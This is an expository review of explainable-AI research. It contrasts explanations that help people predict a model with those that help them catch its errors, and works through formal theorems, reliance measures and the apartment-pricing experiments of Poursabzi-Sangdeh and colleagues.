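# Explanations that make a model predictable and explanations that expose its mistakes

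## What is the difference between predicting a model and judging whether it is right?

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour of AI models understandable to people. Most modern models, including the language models behind chatbots, compute their answers from millions or billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell why a model gave an answer just by looking at those numbers. Researchers therefore produce explanations, which give information beyond the answer itself about why a model answered as it did or how it answers in general. People who oversee AI systems use explanations to predict what a model will do and to notice when it has got something wrong. These two tasks require knowledge of different things, although it is easy to mistake success at one for success at the other.

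Notation from Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, makes the difference exact. Let X be a case, for instance an application for a loan. The function f gives the correct answer to each case, which researchers call the ground truth: here, whether the applicant would in fact repay. The function g is the model, so g(X) is the model's own answer about that applicant. A third function, z, marks the model's errors:

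z(X) = 1 if f(X) ≠ g(X), and z(X) = 0 if f(X) = g(X).

Predicting the model requires knowing g, while catching its mistakes requires knowing z. Both functions exist independently of anyone's understanding. A person has only an approximation of each, and an experiment on "understanding" measures how close one of those approximations is to the actual function. Researchers measure people's grasp of g by asking them to guess the model's output, and their grasp of z by checking whether they follow good advice and refuse bad advice. Chen, Feng and colleagues collected 32 papers with such experiments and knew of no behavioural measure of understanding that fell outside f, g and z.

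### A worked example

Suppose a bank's model predicts whether each of 100 applicants will repay or default, and is right about 80 of them. Two employees look at its work. One is a clerk who has memorised the model's rule but knows nothing about lending, and the other is a banker who knows lending perfectly but has never seen the model.

The clerk can predict all 100 outputs but can only guess which 20 are wrong. If the clerk marks 20 at random, on average four will be real errors and 16 will be sound decisions. Going over the rule again doesn't help, because the rule produced the errors and gives the same answer every time.

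The banker's best guess is that the model will give the right answer, and this guess matches the model's output in 80 cases. After seeing the outputs, the banker compares each with the truth and flags all 20 errors, without having learned anything about how the model works.

Someone who knows both f and g also knows z without waiting for the outputs. That person can work out the truth and the model's answer for an application nobody has submitted yet, and warn if the model will get it wrong.

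| Who | Outputs predicted, of 100 | Errors found, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk (knows g) | 100 | 4 on average, marking 20 at random |
| Banker (knows f) | 80 | 20, once the outputs are visible |
| Someone who knows f and g | 100 | 20, before the model runs |

No real banker knows who will repay, of course, and few real overseers have memorised a model. Most people have partial knowledge of both, and what matters in practice is how much an explanation adds to it. (Chen, Feng and colleagues also prove theorems about when an explanation drawn from g alone can add anything about z.)

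The banker has never seen the model, but would score 80 per cent on a naive test of predicting it just by giving the correct answers. To prevent this, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, balanced their test cases by whether the model was right. With 20 correct and 20 incorrect outputs, giving the correct answers matches the model half the time, which is no better than chance. Tests of error detection have a similar problem. Someone who calls all 100 decisions sound is right 80 times but finds none of the 20 errors, so the cases where the model is wrong need a separate score.

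### What an explanation can look like

Sometimes the model can serve as its own explanation. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason, according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Logistic regression adds up weighted features, such as the debt ratio and the number of late payments, so anyone who has the weights can calculate the sum.

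For larger models, researchers use feature importance, which estimates how much each part of the input influenced the output. Some methods delete or mask a word and measure how much the output changes. LIME fits a small linear model to the large model's behaviour around a single case. A loan officer might then see that the debt ratio counted towards refusal and a long employment record counted against it. With text, the interface usually just highlights the influential words. Example-based explanations show the past cases that the model treats as most similar, much as a doctor might justify a treatment by pointing to case studies.

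Language models can also give a self-explanation, an account in words of why they answered as they did. The model may write it after the answer, or may write out its reasoning first, in a chain of thought. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that researchers introduced chain of thought mainly to get better answers and only later studied it as an explanation.

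A system can also quote evidence alongside its answer, such as a passage from a payslip or the paragraph of a news report that bears on a claim. In a fact-checking experiment in Sun's thesis, participants generally regarded such evidence as the most reliable information they had. Unlike coefficients and feature importance, which carry information about g, a payslip carries information about the applicant, and so about f. It can help an officer check the answer (a property called verifiability) even if the model made no use of it. Self-explanations mix the two kinds of information, since one paragraph may contain claims about the world and claims, open or implied, about how the model decides.

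An explanation can be accurate about the world and still mislead readers about the model. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) report asking GPT-4 whether it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca. It answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that GPT-4 also thinks pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, it answered no. A false explanation can also help readers predict a model's answers. In a hypothetical case from the same paper, a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can. If it also says that penguins can fly, its explanation would have helped a reader predict that answer. A reader who knows about penguins would have learned how the model answers and spotted its error, which is roughly what people hope for from explanations.

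### Simulatability and faithfulness

The usual measure of how well people can predict a model is simulatability, which Lipton introduced in 2016 as a property of models. He wrote that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once, which would mean taking the input and the parameters and stepping through every calculation in reasonable time. By that standard, a long enough list of rules is less transparent than a compact neural network. Lipton treated trust separately, and one sense he gave it was knowing "for which examples" a model is right.

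Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned the idea into tests with human subjects. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, as they first described it, the person sees an input, an output and an explanation, and must say what change to the input would produce a different output. They treated identifying errors separately, as one of the real tasks that could be used to evaluate an explanation, so the papers that introduced the measure already distinguished predicting a model from finding its errors.

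Later researchers have mostly used Hase and Bansal's simpler version of the counterfactual test, in which a person sees the model's answer to one input and predicts its answer to an altered one. This version avoids a flaw in many forward tests, where the explanation gives away the output. A second language model, called a simulator, now often makes the prediction instead of a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports tests in which both human users and language models make the predictions.

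To score an explanation, researchers compare predictions made with and without it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a simulator is right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 0.3. Accuracy here means agreement with the model. The formula doesn't use ground truth, so a model that was wrong about every patient or borrower could still get a perfect score.

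Mayne and colleagues found that self-explanations improved predictions of models' behaviour, with normalised gains of 11 to 37 per cent across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. These results are more encouraging than the Casablanca example from 2023, but between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations still led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but chose to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

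Simulatability overlaps with faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Nobody can observe the true reasoning directly, so Mayne and colleagues test faithfulness by prediction, since a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. But some faithful explanations don't help with prediction. As Chen, Zhong and colleagues note, a print-out of a model's raw weights is perfectly faithful, yet no human could predict anything from it. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and g, so a faithful explanation of a wrong answer accurately describes how the model went wrong, but whether the reader recognises the answer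 as wrong depends on what the reader knows about f.

### Reliance and complementary performance

When people misjudge whether an AI's advice is right, they rely on it too much or too little. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, as when a loan officer accepts one of the model's 20 mistakes. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, as when the officer overturns one of its 80 correct decisions.

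Published figures for over-reliance use different definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found two definitions in about equal use. An officer might make the same mistake as the model before seeing its advice, then keep that answer afterward. The older definition counts this as over-reliance because the final answer matches bad advice. The newer one excludes it because the advice may have changed nothing. It counts only decisions where the person and the model initially disagreed, so people must answer before seeing the advice.

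Complementary performance is when a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the standard condition, which is that the team's loss, a measure of its error, must be strictly lower than both the human's loss and the AI's. In the loan example, suppose the officer alone is right 75 times in 100 and the model alone 80 times. With the model's advice, the officer overturns 10 of its 20 errors and four of its correct decisions. The team is then right 80 + 10 − 4 = 86 times, so performance is complementary. If the officer had overturned 12 correct decisions instead of four, the team would have been right 78 times. That is better than the officer alone but worse than the model alone, so the bank would have done better to use the model alone.

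This second pattern was common in early experiments. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) list one study of fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with AI advice 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent. They argue for directly measuring how accurate people and the AI are together, partly because easier substitutes, such as having people guess the model's prediction, can mislead researchers about which explanations help.

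### Which oversight tasks need which ability

OpenAI (2026), in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*, describes a way to predict, before a model's release, how it will behave. Its researchers take recent conversations, remove the old model's last reply, let the new model write its own, and count how often the replies contain one of 20 kinds of undesired behaviour. According to the accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), they froze the main forecasts, for GPT-5.4, before inspecting the real rates held out for comparison. Across several GPT-5-series models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

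The method runs g itself on realistic inputs and needs no explanation of the replies it counts, which makes it a demanding baseline for any explanation meant to predict. It still requires a standard of correctness, because a person or an automated grader must decide which replies are undesired. It also has limits that explanations might help with. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and past conversations may not resemble what users do with a more capable model.

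When approving a single answer, the loan officer can already see the model's output for that applicant and doesn't need to predict it. The officer needs to know z(X), whether that output is wrong.

Other people who deal with the same model have different needs, which Chen, Feng and colleagues set out by role. A refused applicant may want to know what change would have led to approval. This is Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual question, and it concerns g. An applicant who wants to appeal has to show that the refusal was an error. Developers care most about errors because they intend to change the model. Auditors have to check both the model's rule and its pattern of errors against the law.

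European law calls for both abilities in the same person. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the human-oversight rule of the EU's AI Act, under which the overseers of a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, and to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. They must also remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on that output. The article refers only to "the interpretation tools and methods available" for interpreting it.

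## Can an explanation derived only from the model reveal the model's errors?

The clerk in the loan example knew the model's rule by heart and still had to guess which decisions were wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues argue more generally that an explanation computed from the model alone can teach people to predict the model, but can't help people who already see the model's answer tell whether it is wrong unless they bring some knowledge of the task. The proofs are short, so the claim's scope depends mostly on its assumptions.

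### What the person knows and what the person sees

The proofs use a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An application X passes through g to produce the model's answer, Ŷ. A line through f links X to the truth about the applicant, Y. Arrows run from Y and Ŷ to the error marker, Z. Three more nodes represent the person's beliefs about the truth, the model's answer and the error. Those beliefs depend on H, the person's intuitions about the task, such as a doctor's knowledge of where the prostate lies or a judge's belief that older defendants tend not to reoffend. These intuitions can be wrong, and they don't include general skills such as telling colours apart.

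The diagram doesn't specify which beliefs influence which. A loan officer might decide that an applicant will repay and conclude that the model's refusal was an error, or might distrust the refusal first and then become more confident that the applicant will repay. The direction depends partly on what the officer has seen, so the paper adds an operator called "show". Applying show(Ŷ) gives the person the model's answer. It draws an arrow from Ŷ to the person's belief about Ŷ and deletes every other arrow into that belief, so the two always match.

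Chen and colleagues also divide tasks by what people already know. In an emulation task, such as recognising objects or sorting texts by topic, people know the right answer and the model imitates them. In a discovery task, such as spotting fake hotel reviews or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, people don't know it. Real tasks fall between these extremes. Someone doing an emulation task can find errors without an explanation by comparing Ŷ with the truth, as the all-knowing banker could. The theorems matter in discovery tasks, which include lending.

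### The two theorems

By Theorem 1, an explanation E derived from g alone can improve people's understanding of the model when they cannot see its answer. Without E, people guess Ŷ only from X and their own intuitions, and nothing connects their guess to g. E supplies that connection because g produces both Ŷ and E. The theorem gives an upper bound for people who use the information rationally, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

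Theorem 2 covers people who can see the model's answer, Ŷ. Unless they have relevant intuitions, the explanation E cannot improve their knowledge of the truth or of the model's error beyond what Ŷ already gives them.

1. The explanation method computes E from g and X. Whether this applicant will repay never enters the calculation, so with g and X fixed, E comes out the same either way.
2. Anything E reveals about the truth must therefore come through g. This could happen, because training made g resemble f.
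3. The authors assume, however, that Ŷ is the best prediction g can give for X. Nothing else in g would improve on it, and the person already has Ŷ.
4. A person with no intuitions has nothing to combine E with, so the best course is to accept Ŷ. E adds nothing about Y, and the authors conclude that it adds nothing about Z either.

In discovery tasks, complementary performance is therefore impossible without some assumption about people's intuitions, because someone who can do no better than copy the model cannot beat it.

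The paper illustrates this with an alien who sorts news by topic but understands no human language. Suppose an explanation highlights "basketball" in articles that the model files under sport. The alien learns to expect that label whenever the string appears, as Theorem 1 allows. But if the model files a report on a basketball club's bankruptcy under sport when it belongs under business, the alien can't tell from the highlighted string that the label is wrong.

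### How task knowledge rescues an explanation

People who know something about the task can use an explanation to judge whether the model relied on relevant information. If a model that predicts reoffending relied on race, a judge may reasonably suspect its answer. People can also judge the mechanism, meaning whether the model used the information in a sensible way. Education is relevant to reoffending, but a model that treats more education as a sign of higher risk has probably got the relationship backwards. In both cases the judge's knowledge was there all along and was no use until the explanation revealed what the model had done. (Developers who know the right answers can use explanations in a similar way to debug a model.)

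Both routes fail when the intuition is wrong. One model for detecting fake hotel reviews treated the word "Chicago", which looks irrelevant, as a sign of deception. The word was informative because the reviews were all of Chicago hotels, and people inventing a stay are less likely to mention particular streets or neighbourhoods. Readers who dismissed it would have rejected sound predictions. Working out why it mattered would have taught them something about fake reviews, and Chen and colleagues count adding to people's intuitions for later cases as another way an explanation can help.

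Their own experiment tested whether intuitions affect how people respond to explanations. They recruited 242 people online and asked each to judge whether eight individuals earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Participants saw a prediction and a highlighted feature that were presented as an AI model's output but had been constructed by the researchers. Each profile described someone either young and well educated or older and less educated, such as a 24-year-old with a master's degree or a 46-year-old who had only been to middle school. Among the 136 participants who saw these details, 70 believed that income rises with both age and education and that education matters more. Those 70 agreed with the model at very different rates.

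| Prediction fits | Highlighted feature | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Education | 90.71% |
| Education | Age | 83.57% |
| Age | Age | 25.00% |
| Age | Education | 22.14% |

When the prediction fitted the person's education, highlighting age instead of education cut agreement by about seven percentage points, and only the explanation can account for that difference. Agreement dropped much more when the prediction fitted age, but as the authors acknowledge, this proves little because people who ignored the explanations would have disagreed with those predictions anyway.

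The other 106 participants saw education and age relabelled as "feature A" and "feature B", so they had little to judge by. The paper reports that they agreed with the model 70.64 per cent of the time, against 54.32 per cent for people who saw the real labels, and concludes that people without intuitions rely on the model. But its appendix gives the relabelled group's agreement on each of the eight profiles, and every figure is between 39 and 49 per cent, so the average cannot be 70.64. If the appendix is right, the relabelled group agreed with the model less often than the other group did. Either way, the experiment measured agreement and not accuracy, so it can't show that anyone caught an error, and Chen and colleagues say that it does not directly test the theorems.

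### Confidence scores and reasoning text

Theorem 2 depends heavily on the assumption that Ŷ is the model's best prediction. Even if that is true, a confidence score can reveal something about errors, and the paper's own survey of experiments counts such scores as explanations. Suppose the loan model marks 60 of its 100 decisions "sure", of which 57 are right, and 40 "unsure", of which 23 are right. It is still right 80 times. The unsure decisions are right more often than not, so reversing them would create more errors, and the score cannot improve the prediction. Yet a clerk who knows nothing about lending can use the score to learn more about z. If the clerk picks 20 unsure decisions at random, they will find 8.5 errors on average, compared with four if they pick from all 100 decisions.

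So the part of Theorem 2 about the truth still holds, but the part about errors needs a further restriction. One defence of the part about errors is that the clerk has to know that "unsure" decisions go wrong more often. The only way to establish this is to compare decisions with actual repayments, which brings in f. On this view, a score with a proven record no longer derives from the model alone. Chen and colleagues recommend building f and z into explanations, for instance by reporting that the model is 90 per cent accurate when "Chicago" is an important word.

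Even a proven score doesn't settle what someone with their own opinion should do. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider agents whose probabilities are calibrated, so that 70 per cent of the cases an agent rates at 70 per cent turn out positive. They prove that if a fixed rule for combining the agents' probabilities into a yes or no never does worse than the least accurate agent, it must in effect always follow the same agent, except when another is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident agent can all be less accurate than every agent alone.

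Calibration describes each agent separately, so it doesn't show when one should overrule the other. Say the model gives each of 100 applicants a 95 per cent chance of repaying, and five default. A loan officer who doubted those five should overrule the model on them, but an officer who doubted five others would be wrong every time they overruled it. The model is equally well calibrated in both cases, and only records of its answer, the officer's answer and the outcome for each applicant could distinguish them.

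The assumption that a model's answer is its best prediction does not always hold for language models, because a chain of thought often improves on their immediate answers. Reasoning written after an answer may therefore contain information that the answer lacks. If a model approves a loan and then writes out sums in which the repayments exceed the applicant's income, the reader can catch the error from the model's own text. The reader needs only a little knowledge of the task to do so.

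### Ideal readers and real ones

A result about a very different reader complements the alien's. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, value an explanation by how much it improves decisions. Their benchmark is a perfectly rational agent who knows how often every combination of features, predictions and outcomes occurs, and always takes the best action. If R is this agent's expected payoff, then

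R(case, prediction, explanation) = R(case, prediction).

The explanation is a fixed function of the case and the prediction, so the agent could have worked it out without help. If the agent sees all the model's inputs, even the prediction gives it no new information.

An explanation can help only people who have some relevant knowledge but haven't used all the information in front of them. The alien knows nothing about the task and the ideal agent has already drawn every conclusion the case allows, so neither gains anything. Guo, Ustun and Hullman describe two people who could benefit. One reads the features imperfectly and may find highlighted features easier to interpret. The other has sound beliefs but chooses badly, and can use the explanation to estimate whether the model is right. Guo and colleagues conclude, much as Chen and colleagues do, that an explanation could help someone as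 ignorant as the alien only if it conveyed the truth directly, for example by giving the probability that the prediction is correct.

Their framework also predicts whether explanations will help, based on how much useful information people miss when they decide unaided. They applied it to two older experiments. In the first, participants looking for fake hotel reviews had captured only about a fifth of the available value on their own, and highlighting the words that influenced the model's predictions raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the second, participants judged whether product reviews were positive. The explanations contained almost nothing they had missed, and the effects ranged from −2 to +1 points. But highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points, and the two confidence intervals overlap. Random words carry no information about g,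 so much of the benefit may have come from something other than the model's reasoning, perhaps from people reading more closely.

The ideal agent also has unlimited time. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) instead defines information by what an observer with limited computing power can extract. Decrypting a message adds nothing for an observer with unlimited computing power, but it creates usable information for a limited one, so the rule that processing cannot add information fails. Explanations can also create usable information when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Most people would need a while to decide whether 8,633 is prime. If a model answers that it isn't, because 89 × 97 = 8,633, they can check this with one multiplication. Theorem 2 technically still holds, because the reader has to know how to multiply, but that is much less than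 it takes to find the factors.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested an explanation that draws on the truth as well as the model. The researchers asked 421 people to guess the prices of 12 houses, then revise their guesses after seeing a model's prediction. Some also saw SHAP, a standard form of feature importance. Others saw SHAP with highlights on features containing information that people's guesses tended to miss. The researchers needed real prices and a sample of human guesses to compute the highlights.

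The prediction alone reduced people's percentage error by 5.96 points, SHAP by 5.88, and SHAP with the highlights by 6.94. So the explanation drawn from g alone was no more helpful than the prediction, but the one that also used f reduced error by about one point more. The researchers call this a proof of concept because they had disguised two of the house's features to make sure the model had something to contribute. With a second model that didn't use the disguised features, SHAP with the highlights reduced error by only 5.31 points, less than that model's average across the three conditions.

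More information can also leave real readers worse off, which never happens to an ideal agent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the benefit of AI advice as the value of what it adds to a person's knowledge, minus a penalty for using it badly. The paper's main example is correlation neglect. A doctor who has read a blood test counts it twice if she treats an AI's recommendation as independent confirmation when the AI used the same test. In the paper's model, a weak but informative AI makes the doctor's decisions worse when its information overlaps with hers to an intermediate degree. An explanation showing that the AI relied on the blood test might prevent this, even though it would tell the doctor nothing new about the patient.

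### When overruling the model pays

To improve on a model, a person has to overrule it correctly more often than incorrectly. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive this condition for yes-or-no decisions. Take a person who accepts any answer that they and the model agree on, and intervenes only when they differ. If a is the share of cases in which the person rightly overrules the model and b the share in which they wrongly do so, then

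team accuracy = model accuracy + a − b.

The team is more accurate than the model exactly when a exceeds b, a condition the authors call Human Correction. If the model was more accurate than the person, a team that meets this condition beats both. If the person was more accurate, then for the team to beat both, the person must defer to the model correctly more often than incorrectly.

This is the standard an explanation has to meet. The clerk with confidence scores found 8.5 errors among 20 suspect decisions, more than twice as many as guessing would have found. But overruling all 20 would still have lowered accuracy from 80 to 77 per cent.

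Campagner and colleagues checked their conditions against seven sets of clinical decisions, in which clinicians gave a diagnosis or rating, saw the AI's advice and then decided again. In three of the seven, clinicians with the AI's advice did better than either clinicians or the AI alone. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and Human Correction failed. For example, radiologists reading knee scans overruled the AI rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times, and their final accuracy was 77 per cent, against 80 for the AI alone. Endoscopists examining colorectal lesions overruled the AI rightly 954 times and wrongly 251 times. They also deferred to it rightly more often than wrongly, and their final accuracy was 80 per cent, against 77 on their own and 73 for the AI alone.

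The paper attributes the failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but its counts suggest that clinicians mostly lacked a way to recognise when the AI was right and they were wrong. Radiologists kept an initially correct answer against wrong advice in 202 of 223 cases, but they also kept an initially wrong answer against correct advice in 238 of 284. In the other three failures, clinicians resisted wrong advice about 85 per cent of the time, but they also rejected correct advice in 59 to 66 per cent of the cases where they had started out wrong.

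Calculating any of these numbers requires knowing the correct diagnoses. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that people can measure complementary performance only afterwards, so even a good record doesn't tell a clinician whether to overrule the AI on the next patient.

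## Are errors harder to spot in a model that is easier to predict?

An explanation that helped people predict a model but made them worse at catching its errors would be worse than one that taught them nothing about those errors. Testing for this requires measuring both abilities in the same people. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) did so in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. People corrected the most absurd price least when it came from the model they predicted best, but the other conditions don't support the conclusion that being predictable made the error harder to spot.

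### The same prices, presented four ways

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone saw eight facts about each apartment, including its number of bedrooms and bathrooms, its floor area and its distance from the subway. In the first experiment, 998 people also had a model to help them and 252 did not.

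The model was a linear regression, so it added up weighted features. One version used only two of the eight:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

The other version kept these numbers and added weights for the remaining six features. About half of the people with a model got each version. In each half, some people saw the weights (coefficients), and the rest saw a closed box with arrows showing which features went in.

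The researchers picked apartments for which both versions gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000. So with one exception, described below, everyone saw identical predictions, and any difference between the four conditions came from how the model looked. Comparing a real simple model with a real complex one would have mixed up the effects of presentation and accuracy.

People first practised on ten apartments and learned their actual prices. Twelve new apartments followed. For each one, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. Let m be the model's prediction, a the actual price, u_m the person's guess at the model's prediction, and u_a the person's own estimate of the price. The measures are:

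simulation error = |m − u_m|

deviation = |m − u_a|

prediction error = |a − u_a|

Simulation error measures how well someone can predict the model's output, and prediction error measures how accurate their final judgement is. Whether a small deviation from the model is good depends on the apartment. The researchers wanted people to stay close to the model on the first ten apartments, because it was usually more accurate than they were, and to move away from it on the last two.

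The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, which inflated its predictions for those two apartments. Apartment 11, a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, had sold for $649,000. The two-feature model predicted $1.19 million and the eight-feature model $1.10 million. It was the only apartment for which the displayed predictions differed. Apartment 12 was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, which participants saw as $1.5 million.

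The researchers expected people to predict the visible two-feature model best and to follow it more closely on ordinary apartments. They registered no directional hypothesis for unusual apartments, because someone who understands a model might be better at catching its mistakes or might just follow it more readily. They suspected, though, that visible coefficients would help people catch mistakes.

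### Better predictions of the model, smaller corrections

The version published in 2021 gives the average for each condition in the first experiment. The first three columns of numbers cover the ten ordinary apartments.

| Model shown | Simulation error | Deviation | Prediction error | Estimate for apartment 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
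| Eight features, visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Eight features, hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

As expected, people predicted the visible two-feature model much better than the others (t(994) = −12.06, p < 0.001, where p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the presentation made no difference). But on ordinary apartments they followed it about as closely as they followed the hidden eight-feature model (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5), and their final estimates were no more accurate. Having any model helped a lot, but people still adjusted its prices too much. Based on the published list of apartments, copying the displayed price every time would have given an average error of $165,000.

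The results for apartment 12 contradicted the researchers' hunch. People who saw coefficients deviated less from the inflated price than people who didn't (F(1,994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). On average, those with the visible two-feature model guessed only about $20,000 below that price, while those with the hidden eight-feature model guessed $250,000 below it.

For apartment 11, deviation from the model's price did not differ significantly between the four conditions (F(3,994) = 1.03, p = 0.379), yet people who saw coefficients ended up further from the true price (F(1,994) = 31.98, p < 0.001). This could hardly have happened if everyone had answered between the true price and the model's price, where each dollar closer to the model is a dollar further from the truth, so some people must have answered outside that range. Deviation ignores direction, so an answer above the model's price counts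 as a correction just as much as an answer below it.

The same weakness affects apartment 12. The average estimates differ by about $125,000 between visible and hidden coefficients, but the published sums of squares imply that the average deviations differ by only about $37,000. Both measures suggest harm, but it looks much larger on the first.

On apartment 11, people without a model made smaller errors than people with one (t(1245) = −7.99, p < 0.001). The researchers suspect anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have seen.

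Most Americans are unfamiliar with New York prices, which might have made participants reluctant to overrule the model. So the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high. This time they predicted that visible coefficients would make people worse at correcting the model, especially on apartment 12. The two-feature model with visible coefficients was again the easiest to predict (t(594) = −10.41, p < 0.001), and people who saw coefficients again corrected apartment 12 less (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). On apartment 11, the difference in deviation was again not significant (p = 0.069), but final errors were again larger with visible coefficients (p = 0.008).

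### Asking for an estimate first

The third experiment, with 1,000 new participants, changed the order of events. People estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they heard anything about a model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the model's prediction for each without having to guess it first, and revised their estimates.

The researchers wanted to measure how far people moved towards the model, which deviation cannot show. A person who ends up close to the model may have changed their mind or may have agreed with it all along, and the two definitions of over-reliance disagree about much the same thing. With u₁ as the first estimate and u₂ as the revised one, the usual measure is:

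weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Someone who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.25 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Adopting the model's price gives 1 and ignoring it gives 0. (If the first estimate already equals the prediction, the measure is undefined, and the researchers left those cases out.)

Average weight of advice was 0.64 for both visible models, 0.55 for the hidden two-feature model and 0.60 for the hidden eight-feature model. The preregistered comparison, between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model, showed no significant difference (p = 0.205). Labelling the hidden eight-feature model a "human expert" made no significant difference either.

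The harm from visible coefficients disappeared in this experiment. People who saw them corrected the model about as much as people who didn't, both on apartment 11 (p = 0.337) and on apartment 12 (p = 0.847). According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people with visible coefficients were better at correcting the model here than in the first two experiments, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at each apartment. That is plausible, but nobody assigned people at random to the old procedure or the new one, and the procedures differed in other ways. Practice was shorter in the new one, and when people gave their final estimate, the screen showed their own first estimate instead of their guess at the model's prediction. A good guess at an inflated price is a bad anchor, so people who could predict the model well may have been at a disadvantage in the earlier experiments.

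### Pointing out the odd apartments

To remove the anchor, the fourth experiment again did not ask participants to guess the model's prediction. It used only the two-feature model, visible or hidden, and had 800 new participants. Half of them saw a red message beside the unusual apartments, which began "Attention: This apartment has an unusual combination" and included an instruction to take the layout into account. Both unusual apartments were invented. One was the earlier apartment 12, and the other had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, for which the model predicted $1.1 million. The experiment also switched to a signed measure, u_a − m, so that only estimates below the model's price counted as corrections.

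| Condition | Estimate, 726 sq ft (model: $1.5 million) | Estimate, 350 sq ft (model: $1.1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Visible, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Hidden, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Visible, message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Hidden, message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people who saw coefficients corrected both prices less than people who did not (p < 0.001 for each). This is the paper's best evidence that visible coefficients can make a mistake harder to spot, because the measure now accounts for direction and the awkward anchor is gone.

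With the message, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment (p = 0.996). For the smaller one, it shrank from about $110,000 to $50,000 and was no longer significant (p = 0.101), but that doesn't show that it was gone. The message also lowered the estimates of people who couldn't see the coefficients, so its effect wasn't limited to undoing the harm from showing them. None of the three registered comparisons tested whether the message helped one group more than the other.

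The researchers suggest training a separate model to flag unusual cases, asking people for an estimate before they see the model, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them. They did not test these ideas as designs for a working system. In the experiment, the warnings came from people who already knew which two apartments the model had badly mispriced. An automatic detector would also flag unusual apartments that the model had priced correctly, and might miss ordinary-looking ones that it had mispriced.

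### Was predictability the cause?

If making a model predictable harms error detection, the harm should appear where prediction improved and nowhere else. The first two experiments can test this. Each figure below is the average with visible coefficients minus the average with hidden ones, for a model with the same number of features.

| Effect of showing coefficients | Two features | Eight features |
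|---|---|---|
| Simulation error, experiment 1 | −$74,000 | +$22,000 |
| Estimate for apartment 12, experiment 1 | +$120,000 | +$130,000 |
| Simulation error, experiment 2 | −$8,000 | +$4,000 |
| Estimate for apartment 12, experiment 2 | +$14,000 | +$14,000 |

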